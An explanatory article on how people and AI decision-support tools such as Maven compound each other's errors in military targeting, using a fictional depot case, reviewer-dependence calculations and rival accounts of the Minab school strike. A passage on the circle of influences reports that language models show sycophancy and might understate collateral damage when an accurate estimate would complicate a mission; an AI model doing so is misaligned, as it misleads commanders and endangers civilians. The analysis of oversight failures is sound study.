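# How people and AI systems compound each other's errors in military decisions

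## How an AI-assisted military decision is made

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, identify possible targets and draft written assessments. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or recommends an action, for a person who decides whether to act. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets unaided, are a separate subject.

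An error in an AI-assisted military decision can begin with a person or a program, as when an analyst misreads a photograph or an image-recognition model mislabels a truck. Someone at a later stage may catch the error, or it may become a compounding error, which makes a later stage more likely to err or less likely to correct it. The subject drew wide public attention in 2026, after a cruise missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the US-Iran war, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.

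### What the software does

Some decision-support software only organizes information. For example, it puts all the reports about one place on a single map, or marks every object in a satellite image that looks like a vehicle. The user still has to work out what the marks mean, and can check each one against the image. Other software recommends actions by ranking options, such as which site to strike first or which aircraft to send. Someone has chosen the ranking criteria, such as speed or distance, and a user who sees only the top of the list cannot easily tell whether different criteria would have changed it.

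A language model, an AI system trained to produce text, can write the assessment itself from reports and detections. It mixes observations and inferences in the same tone, which makes them hard to tell apart. A reader can check an image label against the image beside it, but has to go back to the sources to find out whether a wrong sentence in an assessment came from a misread report or had no basis in any of them.

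The Maven Smart System, the US military's data-fusion and targeting platform, combines all of these functions. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces it to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, became the main industry partner. The platform brings satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents into one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes round possible targets in images, and people check the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare ways to strike it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen.

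Language-model tools sit on top of this. Users can ask questions about documents they upload, and assistants can propose courses of action or look for patterns across thousands of detections. These tools ran on Anthropic's Claude when the Iran war began. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon told its vendors to remove the model, and Anthropic has challenged that order in court. CSIS could not establish which model would replace Claude.

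The best-known evidence for Maven concerns speed. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied exercises in which a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war, with about 20 staff instead of more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but it supports this with productivity figures and descriptions of features, and gives no error rates. Probasco does record one error that users caught, when soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

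In September 2026 a Pentagon official said Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A second official said at the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that every US combatant command uses the system, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, supply and budgeting. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), which also cites an official estimate that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. These numbers come from officials who champion the platform.

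Allies are also buying Maven. NATO announced in June that its own Maven system was fully ready, though Germany and France have not adopted the software for their national forces (TVN24, *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, citing Reuters). Poland signed a contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

### One nomination, from image to approval

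The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. Its cycle has six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. Staffs may run several phases at once. Planned targets go through the cycle ahead of time. Targets of opportunity are found during operations and need a quicker response, usually within the current day.

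The example in this section is fictional, but its stages follow US doctrine and published accounts of Maven. Depot 14 is a long shed in a walled yard outside a port town. Six years ago the country's army kept mobile rocket launchers there. The army has since left and a firm that hires out truck-mounted cranes has moved in, but nobody on the staff planning the campaign knows this.

The decision starts with a satellite pass. The commander's guidance makes rocket launchers a high priority, so the intelligence directorate asks for new images of every site that once held them. The people who plan the pass know why the site was chosen, how hazy the sky was, and how many earlier passes showed an empty yard. The next person gets a picture of eight long vehicles without any of this information.

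The picture joins an existing record. US forces keep target information in the Modernized Integrated Database. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with a particular code can create, update or delete a record in the controlled part of the database. Other producers submit a request and wait for someone to validate it. This guards against careless edits but also slows corrections.

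The age of the system makes this worse. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes a database from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual input and whose replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that thousands of people build target lists ahead of possible conflicts, so many entries predate the war in which they are used. The analyst who entered Depot 14 wrote "probable launcher garage" in her notes, but the record gives a category, coordinates and a date without the word "probable".

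Next, the software combines the image with the record. A vision model labels five of the eight vehicles as launchers, because its list of labels includes launchers but not truck-mounted cranes. According to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, machine detections in satellite images appear to the whole staff in Maven in real time, so many people may see them before an analyst has examined them. Because the label matches the record, a ranking program moves Depot 14 to fourth place among 212 candidates. The staff sees the detections and the rank, but not how close the model came to choosing a different label or which low-ranked sites were left off the list. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks calls it the "triage trap" when the workflow determines which options a commander ever sees.

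An analyst has to confirm or reject the labels. She can open the full image and the old record, but she has forty more nominations waiting. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, a remark that CSIS quotes in the platform's favour. Software that gathers the data could give her more time to think about the depot, but her superiors could equally use the saved time to give her more nominations. She looks for a minute, sees long bodies on many wheels, and confirms. The next person sees the word "validated" and can't tell how long she looked or which older pictures she didn't open.

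The nomination then becomes an electronic target folder, which explains how the target is linked to the effect the commander wants. Before intelligence agencies examine the folder, it must also describe possible collateral damage and what intelligence a strike would gain or lose, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. Suppose a language model drafts the summary and writes "recent imagery and prior reporting confirm an active launcher garage". The imagery and reporting both exist, but the reporting is six years old, and the imagery shows long vehicles that one model and one hurried analyst took for launchers. A reader could discover this only from the claim's provenance, the record of where the information came from and what people and programs did to it.

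After a target is nominated, US doctrine divides the review among the staff. Intelligence officers validate and assess the target, a civil-military section advises on civilians and protected sites, and a legal adviser considers the law of war and the rules of engagement. The essay in War on the Rocks explains that in British doctrine the legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, while the policy adviser considers whether they should. Intelligence agencies can also vet the information behind the nomination, though The Decoder describes that step as optional. For Depot 14, the lawyer sees a military garage, a low estimate of civilian harm and a suitable weapon. Her advice is sound if those facts are right, but she has assumed that the site is a military garage. The commander won't see that assumption when he sees that the legal review is complete.

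The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, sees Depot 14 as one line on a prioritised list, with a map, a summary and a column of completed reviews. A thousand strikes in 24 hours works out to about 86 seconds per decision, according to War on the Rocks. That is the average time a single commander would have if they made every decision one after another. Several officers can work in parallel, and staffs prepare many targets before a war starts, so the average does not show how long anyone considered a particular strike.

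After the strike, analysts compare before-and-after images. They see a collapsed roof and record a success, which the platform stores. Unless somebody asks what was under the roof, the record will not include the crane firm.

### Too much trust, too little, and the person who approves

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output that other evidence would have contradicted, as the analyst does when she confirms the launchers without opening the older pictures. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine gave no alert. The staff makes this error if Maven shows no warning of civilian use at the depot and they assume there is none.

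Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people to make crucial and even obvious errors. Their cases come from Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defence. Measuring how strongly the bias affects officers who use newer AI tools requires experiments.

People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting a machine's output when using it would have improved the decision. In a variation on the invented case, the software moves Depot 14 down the list because recent pictures show cranes at work on building sites nearby. An analyst who has seen too many false alarms that week overrides the software and puts the depot back at number four. Training that makes analysts more suspicious of software would help in the original case but do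 harm in this one.

Militaries often respond to worries about AI by saying that there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before anyone carries it out. Depot 14 had such a requirement. It establishes who has the authority, but not what that person knows or how much time they have.

An independent check is a review that uses evidence and reasoning not derived from the output under review. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one error in a hundred. If the second reviewer reads only the first one's summary, the pair may do hardly better than one reviewer. The analyst, the lawyer and the commander all reviewed Depot 14 using the same boxes and the same old entry. A clerk checking the site against the port town's business directory would have provided an independent check.

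### Four influences on the decision

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes AI as part of a larger targeting system of people, institutions and tools. Much of the public debate after Minab was about whether an AI system had made the mistake, and the paper objects that this treats AI as a separate source of error. This section describes four influences within such a targeting system.

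The AI's output is a label, a rank or a drafted sentence. It can be wrong, and its wording can overstate or understate the evidence.

The display is what a user sees of that output. The screen could have labeled Depot 14's vehicles "launcher, or other heavy truck" and shown the date of the old record beside the box, without any change to the underlying model. Maven also adjusts its interface to the user's role and clearance, as Probasco notes, so two officers discussing one target may see different information.

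The group is the people who pass the nomination along, challenge it, or assume a colleague has already challenged it. The lawyer trusted that the analyst had identified the vehicles. The analyst, who had forty nominations waiting, may have relied on later reviewers to stop any doubtful ones.

Framing is how someone describes a mission, situation or question, and it affects what people and AI systems look for and conclude. In the Depot 14 case, the staff asked where the enemy keeps its launchers. If they had asked what the shed is used for now, the intelligence directorate might have requested different images, and the language model would have had to write a different assessment. Framing therefore influences the commander partly through the AI's output, and the display and the group affect how that output reaches the commander. An experimenter can change one of these four factors (framing,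 AI output, display and group) while holding the others constant, but investigators of a real strike find their effects mixed together.

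## The view that human and machine errors reinforce one another

Several researchers argue that people and software reinforce each other's mistakes. For example, a staff that expects to find rocket launchers asks its software about rocket launchers, and the answer strengthens that expectation. If the researchers are right, testing the software and the officer separately will not predict how well they perform together.

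### People, software and shared agency

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, gives the most general version of the view. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) defines agency as the ability to make choices and act. Bode argues that when people work with AI, this ability arises from their interaction and does not belong wholly to either side, which she calls distributed agency. The analyst at Depot 14 chose to confirm the launchers, but the vision model and the people who wrote its list of labels had already narrowed her choice.

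Bode argues that militaries create new weaknesses when they hand tasks to AI. An analyst who used to search images, for example, now supervises a program that searches them, and people have well-documented trouble staying vigilant in that kind of role. Bode is criticizing American and British military planners, who tend to treat AI as a tool that people direct from above. In their view, a force gets the strengths of both by giving machines the tasks they do best and keeping the rest for people. The UK Ministry of Defence adopted this principle in a 2018 concept note.

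Either the person or the machine can have more influence over a decision, but Bode gives several reasons why it may be the machine. People under stress defer to automated outputs, they face more data than they can read, and militaries want to fight at machine speed. Operators of some air defence systems may have only seconds to authorise fire. Militaries also link many systems together, so one system's output can become another's input. Bode infers that if people lose influence in each pairing of person and machine, they will lose more of it across the network. Her policy brief does not measure this in a real network.

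She concludes that the human in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful". Bode (2026) calls the result nominal human control in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, a statement to a UN meeting in Geneva. People appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions, but lack the time, information or mental capacity to perform them. Lacking any one of these is enough to make control nominal. However much time the lawyer had for Depot 14, she did not know that the army had left.

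Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, look beyond the people who approve a decision and describe three groups that an AI system depends on. Developers build the system. Users, such as ministers, commanders and their advisers, act on its output. Integrators fit the system into an existing organisation, train the users and pass information between users and developers. The article is about decisions to go to war, but targeting software depends on the same groups.

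These groups know different things, which makes some errors hard to catch. Perhaps only a developer knows that the vision model has no label for truck-mounted cranes, and only an analyst knows that Depot 14 stands outside a port town where such cranes are common. *Integrators at War* (2025), an earlier version of the article, rates each group on ten topics in a table. It rates developers highly and users poorly on handling data and interpreting the technical problem. It rates developers poorly on the political side of the system and on feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data used to retrain it. The ratings are based on the authors' experience of working with mathematicians and AI experts, not on tests of officers or engineers.

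Rank can stop these groups from sharing what they know. Müller and colleagues warn that staff may keep quiet about faults because powerful users can overrule integrators, or dismiss those who work as outside consultants. They also describe how a journalist joined a Signal chat in which US officials were discussing an impending operation in Yemen, because an incorrect contact suggestion had put a wrong number into one official's phone. The app's encryption worked, but the officials relied on a contact entry that nobody had verified.

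Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the study of automation bias in Tesla cars and air defence, makes a narrower argument in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania. She writes of human-machine teams that "the dangers that matter most emerge from the frictions of their interaction", and rejects the belief that the main risks lie in the technology itself. She argues that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add to the workload of someone already under stress.

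Kahn supports only part of the wider view, and does not claim that human and machine errors reinforce one another. She thinks militaries could manage AI risks better than companies do, because they can test systems thoroughly and control how their people use them. She also gives an example in which less human involvement is safer: US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. However, a targeting staff tells its system what to look for, while the flight computer performs one narrow task without such instructions from the pilot.

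### The circle of influences

None of these sources describes a complete cycle, but their arguments can be combined into one. The way a mission is framed shapes what someone asks the software, and the question shapes the output. The display makes the output look settled, and the group adopts it. That belief then shapes the group's next question.

At Depot 14 the staff asked where the launchers were, so the vision model received pictures of places people already suspected. Modern War Institute's *Shared Understanding at Machine Speed* describes a similar problem in operations involving several services. If the services have not framed the problem together, an AI system may produce technically sound plans that reflect only one service's assumptions. Users may also leave useful detail out of a query. Müller and colleagues cite a 2003 trial of a US military planning aid in which users kept asking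 for one simple way to enter their statement and avoided the tool's richer options.

A user can affect a language model's answer more directly, through the wording of the query. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give answers that fit the user's stated or implied view. Müller and colleagues argue that developers tune language models to produce pleasing and convincing text, which may worsen users' confirmation bias, their tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that a system might understate collateral damage when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They report that sycophancy has appeared in experiments with advanced models, but they give no military case. The circle can also occur without sycophancy. The vision model at Depot 14 had no access to the staff's opinions,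 but its output still depended on where they had pointed the satellite.

The system then displays its output to the commander. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that decision-support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They expect fewer independent checks when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. The commander at Depot 14, for example, never saw how uncertain the label was.

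Numbers may make a display look even more settled. *Why smart teams still make poor decisions*, a blog post from the British project management association APM, describes a hypothetical board that receives an AI-generated score of 89% confidence that a project will deliver. Questioning the score feels like questioning data, so members who would have challenged a colleague's opinion stay quiet and the group organises itself around the number. The post is about civilian boards and its argument is not based on an experiment. Better evidence comes from later studies that gave teams wrong outputs to see whether discussion exposed the error.

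The group asks different questions once it has adopted the output. After the strike on Depot 14, the staff believes that the enemy hides launchers in sheds at the edge of towns. It may then ask for images of similar sheds, and the record of a successful strike will seem to justify the search. Müller and colleagues also describe a slower process. Developers may train future models on decisions that earlier models influenced, which could degrade the models' quality.

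Software can also reduce the number of people involved between one step of a decision and the next. *AI at War*, a newsletter article, notes that Palantir has demonstrated Maven moving from strategic framing to targeting decisions in one workflow, through a conversational interface. One officer could then frame the question, read the answer and ask the next question at the same screen. This would save time but remove colleagues who might have objected.

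An error does not have to grow with each round. If an image taken after the strike shows a crane's arm in the rubble and somebody looks closely, the staff may drop the whole theory about sheds. Whether the error grows depends mainly on whether each round brings in evidence that the previous round did not produce. Müller and colleagues argue that in decisions to go to war, such a correction may never come, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Targeting is easier to check, because people with access can find out afterwards what was in a building, if they try.

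### Compounding or mere addition

Several errors can affect one decision without reinforcing each other. Suppose the vision model mistakes the cranes for launchers, and a mission planner separately misreads a fuel figure. Together, the two errors may do more damage than either would alone, but the wrong label did not cause the planner to misread the figure.

The errors compound if the label affects the review. An analyst who sees the word "launcher" beside a vehicle may overlook the crane's arm folded along its roof, which she would have noticed in an unmarked image. More generally, errors compound when a reviewer is more likely to make an error because an earlier stage made it. An experimenter could test for this by giving two groups of analysts the same image and records, and showing only one group the wrong label. If that group misses the cranes more often, the label caused the difference.

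Published uses of the term do not always meet this standard. *Algorithms of war* (2023), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, comes close. It describes compounding errors in which a small flaw in one algorithm's recommendation feeds into a second algorithm and skews its output. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists automation bias, rationalisation bias and compressed decision cycles as "compounding effects" of using language models in command. Each could impair a decision, but listing them does not show that one makes another worse. Short deadlines might well increase automation bias, because checking takes time, but researchers would have to measure the bias at different decision speeds to find out.

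A machine can also weaken human review without giving the reviewer a wrong answer to copy. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, gives an example in a 2026 opinion piece for Military Times. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982, often halted with poorly explained error messages, and the operator had to press a key to continue. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day, and they did the same when it really malfunctioned. One operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. There were six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

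The operators confirmed without checking because frequent false alarms had taught them to, not because they believed a false reading. This fits the definition of compounding, and an analyst who dismisses hundreds of bad detections a week might learn the same habit. However, the case has no comparison group of operators who saw only rare and meaningful warnings, so it suggests a cause but does not measure its strength.

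### Three reviewers and one wrong nomination

A calculation with hypothetical figures shows how much dependence between reviewers can matter. Suppose three people review each nomination, and any one of them can stop it. Each misses 20% of wrong nominations. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a wrong nomination is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that the last two reviewers repeat the first one's verdict half the time and review the case independently the other half. The first reviewer misses the error 20% of the time. When she does, the other two both miss it whenever they copy her, and 4% of the time when they work independently. The chance that all three miss it is therefore 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.104, or 10.4%, which is 13 times the chance if all three work independently.

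Auditing each reviewer separately would not reveal that they tend to miss the same errors. The second reviewer misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, but only 10% of those that the first one caught, because she copies correct verdicts too. Overall, she still misses 20% of errors. Her commander would have to compare the reviewers' verdicts case by case to see the pattern.

Even that comparison could mislead, because reviewers may fail together on difficult cases even if nobody copies anyone. Suppose half of the wrong nominations are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other half have hazy images, and each reviewer misses 35%. Each reviewer's average is again 20%, but about 2.2% of wrong nominations now get past all three.

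| Illustration (each reviewer misses 20% overall) | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 20% | 0.8% |
| Easy and hard cases, no copying | 31% | 2.2% |
| Last two copy the first half the time | 60% | 10.4% |

Only the bottom row involves compounding. In the middle row, the haze causes both mistakes, so hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second would change nothing. The test therefore requires a comparison in which the experimenter controls what the later reviewer sees. Records of past strikes could show that reviewers often missed the same errors, but they would rarely show why.

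In the example, reviewers who copy half the time still cut the share of wrong nominations that get through from 20% to 10.4%. The Military Times piece's claim that the illusion of human oversight is worse than no oversight at all would therefore hold only if the other reviewers' presence made the first reviewer much less careful. Her miss rate would have to rise above about 38% before the panel did worse than she would alone at her usual standard. People may relax that much when they expect colleagues to catch their mistakes, but someone would have to measure it.

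### One report counted three times

Errors can also compound when every reviewer thinks carefully and nobody defers to the software. This happens when one piece of evidence reaches decision-makers by several routes and looks like several pieces of evidence.

In another example, the odds that a site is military are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, before any new report arrives. A report then describes the site as military. Such reports are four times as likely to appear when a site is military as when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the old odds by that ratio. This gives new odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

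Counting sites gives the same result. If the source flags 8 of the 10 military sites and 18 of the 90 civilian ones, then 8 of the 26 flagged sites are military. The report has tripled the probability that the site is military, but the site is still more likely to be civilian.

Now the same report appears in three places, and the staff treats these as three independent sources. It multiplies the odds by 4 three times, which gives odds of 64 to 9 and a probability of 64/73, or 88%. Even counting the report twice would give 64%. The 88% figure would be justified if three sources had each observed the site separately, but here the second and third appearances add no new information.

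At Depot 14, the vision model's label could appear as a box on the map, a reason for the site's high rank and a sentence in the written summary. An officer who distrusts the box might look for confirmation in the summary and find it. Telling her to be more sceptical of AI would not help much, because she is already being sceptical when she checks a second source. She needs to know where each item came from, so that she can see that all three are based on one label. For the same reason, Bode recommends that users be able to compare an AI system's outputs with other sources of data and intelligence. The comparison helps only if those sources did not supply the output.

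Real staffs rarely calculate odds, and an experienced officer may suspect that two similar reports trace back to the same source. The example shows how far repetition could mislead a staff that did not suspect this, but not how often that happens.

### What the view predicts and what would refute it

Some of the theory behind this view cannot be refuted by experiment. If Bode says that agency lies in the relations between people and machines, she is proposing a way to describe decisions. The separate claim that errors compound leads to predictions that can be tested.

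This view predicts that individual analysts who see a wrong label will make the same error more often than analysts who have the same evidence without the label. The gap should widen when time is short or when the screen doesn't show where the label came from. It should narrow when analysts record their own judgement before seeing the software's, or when they consult a source that the software did not use.

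The view also predicts that extra reviewers will add little protection if they all read the same summary. A more accurate vision model should sometimes improve results less than its test scores suggest, because analysts come to trust it and check less. Finally, two staffs that have the same intelligence but start with different questions should tend to reach different conclusions. Experiments that vary only the wording of a query can test part of this prediction.

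The view would be weakened if analysts who saw the wrong label missed the error no more often than analysts who didn't, or if the label made them more careful and they caught more errors. It would also be weakened if panels failed together no more often than expected from the difficulty of their cases. If results like these held up among trained officers working under time pressure, errors in military decisions would mostly add up rather than reinforce one another, and it would make sense to fix the worst component first.

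Evidence for one step in the cycle would not prove that the whole cycle occurs. A wrong label could mislead an analyst today without affecting what her staff asks tomorrow. To test the whole cycle, researchers would need to follow teams through several rounds and let them choose each new query. All teams would have access to the same evidence, but half would begin with a misleading framing and half with a neutral one. The errors would be reinforcing one another if the gap between the two groups' beliefs widened with each round, and the teams would be correcting themselves if it closed.

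*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) observes that most earlier studies test a single decision, or one person with one AI agent. In its own experiment, players of a game made a series of linked decisions, took advice from several AI agents and learned the results only later. The researchers concluded that players were biased in how they assigned blame for errors. A targeting staff also receives advice from several systems and may wait days for a damage assessment, although the experiment did not involve a military operation. If the staff blames the wrong source for an error, it may change a part of the process that was working and leave the original error in place.

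## Three rival views of where the errors come from

Three other accounts compete with the view that people and software reinforce each other's mistakes. According to the first, soldiers distrust machines and so ignore good advice. According to the second, the errors come from old data, small staffs, haste and command decisions, which would do the same damage without AI. Supporters of the third accept that decisions made with AI go wrong, but expect decisions made without it to go wrong more often.

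### Good advice ignored

Some researchers think people more often ignore AI targeting advice than follow it, although most warnings assume automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine. *Black Box Warfare*, a study of Israeli military personnel that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) highlighted in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. It argues that trust varies with the person, the stakes and what the interface shows.

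Soldiers have had good reasons to distrust AI tools. According to Pentagon figures in a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Livingstone cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. An Air Force general said in 2021 that an experimental targeting program had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence rating was 90%. Newer models may be much more accurate, but officers who started with tools like these may be slow to recognize the improvement.

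Being responsible for a strike may add to a commander's distrust of the software. Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in March that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will ultimately answer for a strike. That gives commanders a motive to insist on their own judgement, especially when civilians may die. But fear of blame could also lead them to follow the software, so that they can point to it afterwards.

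Distrust is a mistake only when the software deserves more trust than it gets. Suppose an analyst and a program each label an object as either a launcher or a crane, and their mistakes are unrelated. With the 2024 figures, the analyst is right and the program wrong in 0.84 × 0.40 = 33.6% of cases, while the program is right and the analyst wrong in 0.16 × 0.60 = 9.6%. The analyst is therefore right in 78% of disagreements, and she does well to overrule the program. If a new version is right 90% of the time, those shares become 8.4% and 14.4%, so the program is right in 63% of disagreements and the analyst would be making a mistake if she kept overruling it out of habit.

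People who hold this view can accept much of the case for reinforcement. If trust depends on what the interface shows, then the interface affects how well people catch errors. Distrust can also compound errors, because when an analyst wrongly dismisses a warning, the lawyer may assume the analyst has checked it.

The views conflict over how a wrong label affects the person who reviews it. If officers start out suspicious, the label will often make them look harder, and they will catch many machine errors at the first review.

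### Old data, thin staffs and haste

The former officials who spoke to Albergotti after Minab said that the US military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed compound is usually on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers can review. If an entry on that list is wrong, the missile will go to the wrong place whichever program displays the entry. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

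Ihor Matviyuk, who runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, had no inside knowledge of the strike but came to a similar conclusion. He told Livingstone that the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates it was given, and that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. He also said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the Ukrainian front because of camouflage, and that an operator always commands the final strike.

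Old entries survive when nobody has time to look at them, and a better vision model would not have reversed the decisions that left people short of time. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. In February, according to a Politico report that Livingstone cites, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth cut the workforce of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90%. He also cut Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says the collapse of diplomatic talks left planners only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets.

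Palantir makes a similar argument in its own defence. It says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Louis Mosley, its head for the UK and Europe, told the BBC that "responsibility always remains with the military organization" (International Business Times, *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, 2026). Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, told CBS News that human error was the likely cause, but advised waiting for the final investigation (Asianet Newsable, *PLTR Stock At Record High*).

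Palantir has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Mosley's remark is about who must answer for a strike and doesn't address whether the software changed what the reviewers did. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Bloomberg found that investigators blamed over-reliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and outdated images. Sankar says Bloomberg is wrong.

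Old data can cause an error that software then helps to spread. Bloomberg reported that some military personnel expected Maven to spot outdated information, which Palantir says was not its job. If reviewers checked less because they thought the software had already checked, they let through an old entry they might otherwise have caught. An essay that Palestina Komitee, a Dutch solidarity group, reposted combines the two explanations: some people failed to update a database, and others built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

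The accounts disagree about what the same staff would have done without the software. Planners might have chosen fewer targets and spent longer checking each one, in which case the software helped the error go unnoticed. But under the same orders and deadline, they might have rushed through the same thousand targets by hand. The software would then have played no real part in the error, or might even have given them a little more time to check.

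Sankar's own figures show why this is hard to judge. He says that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks, which is 4,000 hours of work if each of them worked 40 hours a week. The military has lost nothing of value if they spent that time copying coordinates between systems, but if some of them spent it looking at photographs, it has lost many chances for somebody to notice a crane.

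### Better on balance than people alone

Supporters of military AI compare it with a tired staff that has more data than it can read. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error at Minab because it can take in far more information than people. Albergotti says an internet search or a closer look at satellite images might have revealed the school. Sankar says AI also makes safety checks more consistent.

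Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, defended the tools in a March video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He said that they sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and that people always decide what to shoot and when. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that his teams used AI every day and that "humans are always in the loop", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026).

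Cooper gave no figures to show that the decisions were smarter as well as faster. A month later, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) reported more than 13,500 strikes and described the damage to Iran's forces in detail. It did not mention AI or give the number of strikes that hit the wrong target.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out its argument for speed before the war. In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January, it told its leaders to build an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth writes in the memo that military AI is a race and that "speed wins". He asks leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The Decoder's *The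 Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy for warships and Marine Corps units adopts the same trade-off.

The memo gives a reason to think that speed could also reduce errors. Hegseth wants to give operators tools, collect feedback "within days not years", and field the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A force that works this way should find and fix faults early. The memo also orders every part of the department to list its databases and explain how to access them. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office has seven days to justify the refusal. Better links between databases would help with the old records that the former officials blame.

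Other parts of the memo could make errors harder to notice. It requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI and bases future funding mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact", but it does not require error rates. It requires leaders to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and evaluation, and it creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It does require benchmarks for the objectivity of AI models, which might reveal sycophancy if designed to, although the stated concern is ideological bias. Frequent new models would also give users little time to learn when to trust each one.

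Whether aided decisions are better depends partly on whether one counts errors per strike or in total. Sankar has said that AI let US forces do more than twice as much per day, according to International Business Times. Suppose, for illustration, that one aided strike in 1,000 hits the wrong target. A force that made 13,500 aided strikes would then hit about 14 wrong targets. An unaided force that struck half as often and erred 1.5 times per 1,000 strikes would have a higher error rate but would hit only about ten wrong targets. A supporter could reply that a faster campaign may end sooner, and that the launchers a slower force leaves standing can also kill people. Albergotti, who sides with the supporters and compares military AI to self-driving cars, still warns that automation could make deadly errors at scale.

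Supporters concede that the tools have limits. Sky Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told a conference that language models save hours in some places but that using them in others "makes absolutely no sense", according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics. After Minab, Palantir built additional AI to double-check more of the targeting work. Cooper's assurance that people make the final decision also implies that the outputs need checking.

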